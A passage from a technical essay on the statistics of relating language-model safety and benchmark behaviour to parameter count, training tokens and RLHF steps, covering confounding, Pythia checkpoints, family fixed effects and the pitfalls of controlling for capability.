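Scaling tokens with size causes a different problem. If every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, then log D = log 20 + log N, and for base models the equation becomes

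y = (a + d log 20) + (b + d + m log 20) log N + m (log N)²

Even without an interaction, the slope gives only the sum b + d. An interaction would bend the curve, but so would an effect of size that grew or shrank with size. Adding more models at the same ratio doesn't solve either problem.

To separate b from d, the models need different numbers of tokens per parameter. Leaving out the interactions, we can rewrite the equation as

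y = a + (b + d) log N + d log(D/N)

The estimate of d, the effect of tokens, therefore comes from comparing models of similar size that have different ratios of training tokens to parameters. The effect of size, b, is the overall slope minus d, so if d is 3 points too high, b is 3 points too low. The ratio also has to vary independently of size. Anthropic's models covered a 4,000-fold range of tokens per parameter, but each ratio occurred at only one size.

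To see how much variation a regression needs, suppose a researcher has 20 base models, with the same ten sizes trained at each of two ratios of training tokens to parameters. Refusal rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

| Tokens per parameter | Standard error of d (points per tenfold increase in tokens) |
|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | 5.9 |
| 20 and 100 | 2.6 |
| 20 and 400 | 1.4 |
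| 20 and 2,000 | 0.9 |

In the invented refusal table, ten times the text added 10 points. Ratios of 20 and 40 would barely detect an effect that large.

The number of RLHF steps also has to vary independently, and existing models are weakest on this requirement. If R isn't known, researchers have to leave it out, and b absorbs part of its effect. Suppose a tenfold increase in size adds 5 points to the refusal rate, every 1,000 RLHF steps add 20 points, and developers give models 300 more steps for each tenfold increase in size. A regression without R would estimate the effect of size as 5 + 0.3 × 20 = 11 points. Using Ganguli and colleagues' 88 combinations of size and steps would avoid this error, but their paper doesn't give token budgets, so d can't be estimated from them.

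### Coverage of tokens per parameter

Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, worked out what a fixed ratio does to formulas for pretraining loss. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, setting D = kN gives

L = E + A/N^α + (B/k^β)/N^β

If α and β were equal, the last two terms would merge into one, and the data could determine only the combined coefficient A + B/k^α. The published exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, are close enough that A and B are still hard to estimate separately. For a set of small models at one ratio, the calculated confidence interval for A was roughly 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the combined coefficient.

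Kricheli and colleagues also derived a quick test that researchers can apply before training anything. It uses the planned ratios and an estimate of β to predict the condition number, which compares how well the data determine different combinations of A and B. A condition number of 100 means that the best-determined combination has a standard error a tenth as large as the worst. With a maximum of 100, ratios of 20 and 400 pass the test. Ratios of 20 and 100 fail it, although an exact calculation for the sizes in their study gave a condition number of 80, which is within the limit.

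They found 24 published studies that fitted a formula in both N and D and whose training ratios they could recover. Eleven passed and thirteen failed, three of them because they used a single ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues' study passed easily, with ratios from 0.04 to 341. Most of the failures missed the target by less than a factor of four, so their estimates of the separate effects of size and tokens are shaky but still of some use.

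Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect of poor coverage by training two sets of models with 5 to 77 million parameters. The narrow set used twelve ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the grid crossed ten sizes with twelve amounts of text. The narrow set's fit explained 98.5% of the variation in its own training runs, compared with 95.3% for the grid's. On held-out models, the narrow set's fit explained 83.7% and the grid's 93.2%, and the grid had the smaller error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. A close fit is therefore weak evidence that a regression has separated size from tokens. On Wikipedia text, one narrow fit implied that ten times the compute calls for a model 2.3 times as large, while the grid's fit implied 4.8 times.

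The 97.3% overstates the strength of the evidence, because the comparisons reuse the same training runs with different settings of the fitting program. The advantage also didn't carry over to other people's models: in five public collections with 984 fully trained models, grid-like subsets beat equally large subsets with only a few ratios just 47% of the time. The algebra holds at any scale, but it is still unknown how much it matters for large models.

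When all models have the same ratio of training tokens to parameters, the effects of tokens and model size are harder to separate for a safety test than for loss. The two exponents in the loss formula differ slightly, which gives weak evidence of the separate effects. The regression on log N and log D has no such difference, so without interaction terms it cannot separate b and d at all.

### Sixty-four Pythia checkpoints

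Pythia's saved checkpoints cover many combinations of model size and training tokens, which most model families' releases do not. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, tested eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each after training on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 300 billion tokens. They used ten tasks from McKenzie and colleagues' contest and two versions of TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true statements to popular misconceptions, such as the belief that antibiotics treat viral infections. For each task, they regressed accuracy on log N, log D and their interaction.

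The published regression results are t-values, which are coefficients divided by their standard errors. Every model size has the same eight checkpoints, so the three explanatory variables are uncorrelated and we can approximate the coefficients from the t-values. In the table, a coefficient of −0.5 means that accuracy falls by half a standard deviation when the variable rises by one standard deviation. The t-values are in brackets.

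| Task | Size | Tokens | Interaction | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | −0.66 (−24.72) | −0.64 (−23.89) | −0.32 (−12.02) | 96% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | −0.61 (−10.90) | −0.64 (−11.45) | −0.17 (−2.97) | 81% |
| Memo Trap | −0.51 (−10.05) | −0.58 (−11.34) | −0.50 (−9.71) | 84% |
| Resisting Correction | +0.47 (5.13) | +0.51 (5.63) | −0.17 (−1.89) | 51% |

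One standard deviation is about a fivefold increase in parameters or a 4.4-fold increase in tokens. On the first version of TruthfulQA, ten times the tokens therefore lowered scores about as much as ten times the parameters. At equal compute, larger models train on fewer tokens, so the two effects would nearly cancel, and models near the middle of the grid would show almost no trend with size.

In Memo Trap, the model must end a famous saying with a different last word. The interaction between model size and training tokens is almost as large as their main effects on this task. According to the fit, more training hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 200 million parameters, but it hurt a 5.6-billion-parameter model nearly twice as much as the average model. Any single figure for the effect of size on this task therefore depends on the number of training tokens.

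Results on Resisting Correction show how a linear regression can miss a decline in performance. The main effects of model size and training tokens are both positive and their interaction isn't statistically significant, which suggests that bigger and longer-trained models copy a faulty sentence more faithfully. But the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. A decline in one corner of the grid barely affects a plane fitted to all 64 points. Michaelov and Bergen saw it because they also plotted the results, and they point out that a linear analysis can't account for it. In Anthropic's family, only the 52-billion-parameter model showed a similar late decline, so a size threshold taken from one family wouldn't have fitted the other.

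### Eight runs counted as sixty-four

The t-values assume that the 64 checkpoints are independent, which leaves 60 degrees of freedom after fitting four coefficients. But the checkpoints come from only eight training runs, and checkpoints from the same run share that run's random variation, as in a split-plot trial.

If a share ρ of the unexplained variation is common to all eight checkpoints of a run, the true standard error of the size coefficient is √(1 + 7ρ) times the reported one. With ρ = 0.5, this factor is 2.1. There are then effectively eight observations of size and six degrees of freedom, so a t-value has to exceed 2.45 to be significant at the 5% level.

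| Task | Reported t-value for size | t-value if half the unexplained variation is shared |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | −24.7 | −11.7 |
| Memo Trap | −10.1 | −4.7 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.2 | −2.0 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.2 | −1.5 |

Only the first two results hold up comfortably, though the true value of ρ is unknown. Michaelov and Bergen recognise that a model may have quirks that another of the same size would lack, but their significance tests don't account for this.

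Chance variation shared by checkpoints from the same run affects the token coefficient less, but all eight models were trained on the same text in the same order, so a stretch of unusual text could shift all their scores at the same point in training. The interaction between size and tokens has the same weakness as the size effect, because it is estimated by comparing how quickly scores change with training in only eight runs.

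A regression can account for all this by giving each run its own random intercept and slope, or by resampling whole runs to estimate uncertainty. Neither method adds information about size. Learning more about size requires more runs, such as van der Wal and colleagues' repeated trainings of the smaller Pythia models.

### Better explanations, similar forecasts

Splitting compute into parameters and tokens should also improve forecasts, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia checkpoints on school and competition mathematics. They fitted the success rate with two formulas, one using compute alone and the other using parameters and tokens separately. They then used checkpoints trained with less compute to predict the success rate of the finished 12-billion-parameter model.

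The formula with N and D fitted the whole set of checkpoints more closely, but its forecasts for the largest model were not significantly better. Its errors for the checkpoints with the most compute were relatively large even when the fit included them. Forecasts from both formulas became reliable only once the fit included checkpoints within roughly a factor of 100 of the target's compute.

One reason may be that the target model had 25 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the compute formula follows from the formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens when developers divide their compute optimally between the two. For a model near that optimum, separating parameters from tokens therefore adds little.

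Many current models are trained far from the compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. Alibaba trained every size of its Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter and took about as much compute as a 33-billion-parameter model trained on 660 billion tokens. A formula based on compute alone gives these two models the same forecast, so predicting how a small, heavily trained model will behave requires both the parameter count (N) and the number of training tokens (D).

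Schaeffer and colleagues used Pythia because they knew of no other public model family with enough sizes and checkpoints and known token budgets. The lack of alternatives seriously limits regression in general, because Pythia's largest model has only 12 billion parameters and none of its models has had RLHF.

### Ninety-two models from different developers

The alternative is to pool models from many developers. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) covers 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters and records their architecture and training data as well as N and D. It predicts benchmark scores with decision trees, which sort models by one feature at a time and don't assume linear effects. Adding the architecture and data features to N and D reduced prediction error on every benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

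TruthfulQA is the benchmark closest to safety. Guessing the median score for every model gave an average error of 3.7 points, and a straight-line regression on log N and log D reduced this only to 3.4. Decision trees with the same two variables reached 2.8, and adding the design features lowered the error to 2.3. On a test of school science questions, the straight-line regression cut the error from 13.2 points to 4.9. Liu and colleagues note that TruthfulQA scores seem to fall and then rise with scale, which a straight line can't fit. A safety researcher who fits only the simple equation could mistake the poor fit for evidence that size hardly matters.

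In a regression on existing models, those whose output resembled web text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA. The regression alone couldn't show that web text was the cause, because developers who use less of it may also do other things differently. Liu and colleagues checked this by training 460-million-parameter models on different shares of web text. Accuracy fell as the share rose, although a more sensitive loss-based measure was slightly better at 50% web text than at 30%. It is sensible to use regressions on existing models this way, to find ideas for small experiments.

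Liu and colleagues left out models with any training after pretraining, so their results can't show the effect of RLHF, and their data excludes most models that people use.

### Exposure to the test task

Base models also differ in how much they were trained on the kind of question a test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean training on material that resembles the test, such as multiple-choice questions, but doesn't include the test's own questions. The practice is legitimate, and developers have done more of it over time.

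Their regression was

accuracy = chance level + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × (1 if the model dates from after November 2023, otherwise 0)

where c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on school mathematics problems. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, and both gaps shrank to about half a point. They treated each model family as one group when they calculated uncertainty, which avoids counting related models as independent evidence.

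The practice material also lowered the threshold, without any change to the models' size or pretraining. In the older models, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute. After these models trained on 64,000 practice examples, it began to rise at 5.6 × 10²⁰. The team compare this to moving from the scale of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model to that of its 410-million-parameter model.

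Safety tests probably have the same problem, since a model trained to refuse one style of dangerous request will look safer on a test written in that style. Researchers could give every model the same safety fine-tuning before testing it. This would show how well models of different sizes learn safe behaviour from the same training, but not how safe they are as released, because the fine-tuning would remove some of the differences between them.

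### Do larger open models behave more safely?

Two recent studies compared chat models of many sizes and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) attacked 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters and measured how often they gave harmful answers. They found no general relation between size and safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, while larger GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-R1 distilled models were less safe.

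*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on nine aspects of safety, security and privacy. Within the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, overall scores rose with size up to about 4 billion parameters and then levelled off. Qwen3.5, for example, went from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, but gained only 3 more points by 27 billion. Its score rose by about 21 points per tenfold increase in size up to 4 billion parameters, and by about 3.5 points per tenfold increase after that.

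The two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues used the success rate of the most effective attack on each model. The aiXamine score averages resistance to attack with factual accuracy, secure programming and several other qualities, some of which probably improve with general ability. A larger model could get more facts right while becoming easier to manipulate, and both studies would then be correct.

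Some of the trends are also based on very few models. The Gemma trend in Li and colleagues' study is based on only two, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. A line through two points always fits perfectly, and chance alone would make it slope up or down.

Deniz and colleagues describe their comparisons within families as controlled because the models share an architecture and post-training and "differ only in size", but the Qwen3 models also differ in post-training. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes four stages of post-training for the flagship models, including two rounds of reinforcement learning. The smaller models instead learned largely by imitating the output of larger ones (distillation). Alibaba chose distillation because it worked much better than reinforcement learning for small models.

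Distillation could easily affect safety scores. Deniz and colleagues found that one kind of distillation reduced a model's robustness to adversarial text from 56.9 to 2.6 without changing its size. In that case, the student only imitated fixed examples from its teacher. Qwen3's small models also learned from feedback on their own answers, which Deniz and colleagues think protects robustness, so such a severe collapse is less likely. Distillation could even bias the results in the opposite direction by bringing small models close to their teacher's behaviour. Scores would then level off at a smaller size than if every model had gone through the same reinforcement learning. The 4-billion-parameter plateau may therefore partly reflect how developers train small models. The Qwen3.5 figures need a separate check because that later family may have been trained differently.

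Token budgets can also differ within a family. Qwen3's were equal, but Google trained the first Gemma models on 3 trillion tokens at 2 billion parameters and 6 trillion at 7 billion, according to *Gemma* (2024). The Gemma 3 family runs from 1 to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes distillation for the whole family, so at least that part of the method didn't depend on size. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on 12 trillion tokens, according to *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026). A researcher should compare this token budget with those of the other Gemma 3 models before attributing a trend in the family to size.

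Even N is ambiguous for some of these models. The largest Qwen3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters, of which it uses only 22 billion for each token. It would be the largest model in Li and colleagues' study by total parameters, but a medium-sized one by active parameters. Training compute depends on active parameters, so a regression that includes mixture-of-experts models should report results with both counts.

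### Comparing within families

Pooled regressions can mislead when the models in newer families are smaller, trained for longer and have better post-training. In this invented example, family B is the newer one.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-small | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 60% |
| A-large | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65% |
| B-small | 1 billion | 20 trillion | 75% |
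| B-large | 10 billion | 20 trillion | 80% |

Within each family, refusals rise by 5 points for a tenfold increase in size. A regression on size alone, using all four models, gives a fall of about 4.5 points because the newer family refuses more and happens to have smaller models.

The usual remedy is to give each family its own constant in the regression, called a fixed effect. This constant absorbs whatever a family's models share, including undisclosed post-training, and the regression recovers the 5-point effect of size here. But each family in the table used a single token budget, so the fixed effect absorbs the effect of tokens too. If the researcher replaces the fixed effects with log D, the regression fits all four models perfectly and gives an effect of 19 points for ten times the tokens. It would give the same figure if tokens had no effect and the whole difference came from better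 post-training.

Qwen3-14B and Qwen2.5-14B have the same nominal size, but Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about twice as many tokens. Deniz and colleagues found that the newer model scored 3.3 points higher overall and 6.8 points lower on privacy. These differences can't be attributed to the extra tokens alone, because the data and post-training also changed. A regression with family fixed effects compares models only within each family, so only families that vary the token budget between sizes, like the first Gemma, provide any information about tokens. If such a family has just two models, it can't separate the effect of tokens from the effect of size.

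Fixed effects don't control for post-training that varies within a family, as it does in Qwen3. Some Qwen models come in two versions, one for ordinary chat and one for long reasoning, both built on the same base model. The two versions have the same size and pretraining, but Li and colleagues found that they differed significantly in safety. Li and colleagues also caution that safety data, methods and effort aren't comparable across developers.

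A single slope for all families also assumes that size has the same effect in each family. If Gemma models really become safer with size and Llama models less safe, the average slope describes neither family correctly. The regression can fit a separate slope for each family, but with two or three models per family the estimates will be very uncertain.

### Why controlling for capability can backfire

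Large models are usually more capable, but adding a general ability score to the regression to account for this removes any effect of size that works through ability, as matching models on loss does.

But adjusting for ability can also make size appear to have an effect that it doesn't have. Ability depends on size, but also on data quality and training methods, which researchers usually can't measure. A small model that matches a large one in ability probably had better training. If better training also makes models safer, small models will look safer than equally capable large ones because of their training.

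In a simplified version, let K be ability and Q the quality of training, with

K = log N + Q

y = h log N + s Q

where h is the true effect of size on the behaviour and s is the effect of training quality. Substituting Q = K − log N gives

y = s K + (h − s) log N

Suppose size has no effect (h = 0) and each unit of quality adds 5 points to the refusal rate. At equal ability, a model ten times as large will refuse 5 points less often. If N and Q are unrelated, a regression without the ability score correctly estimates no effect of size, so adding the score makes the estimate worse.

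The *Qwen3 Technical Report* shows how such pairs arise. Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about as well as Qwen2.5 base models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. Google describes the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 chat model as competitive with the 27-billion-parameter model from the previous generation. A regression that controls for ability would in effect compare these models with each other, and any difference in safety between the generations would look like an effect of size.

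The bias is smaller when all the models share the same data and training method, because Q then hardly varies. Du and colleagues' equal-loss comparisons used such models. When the models come from different developers, a researcher can report the size effect with and without the ability score. If the two estimates differ, size may be acting partly through ability, or the adjustment may be introducing a bias. The researcher can't tell which from the regression without a measure of training quality.
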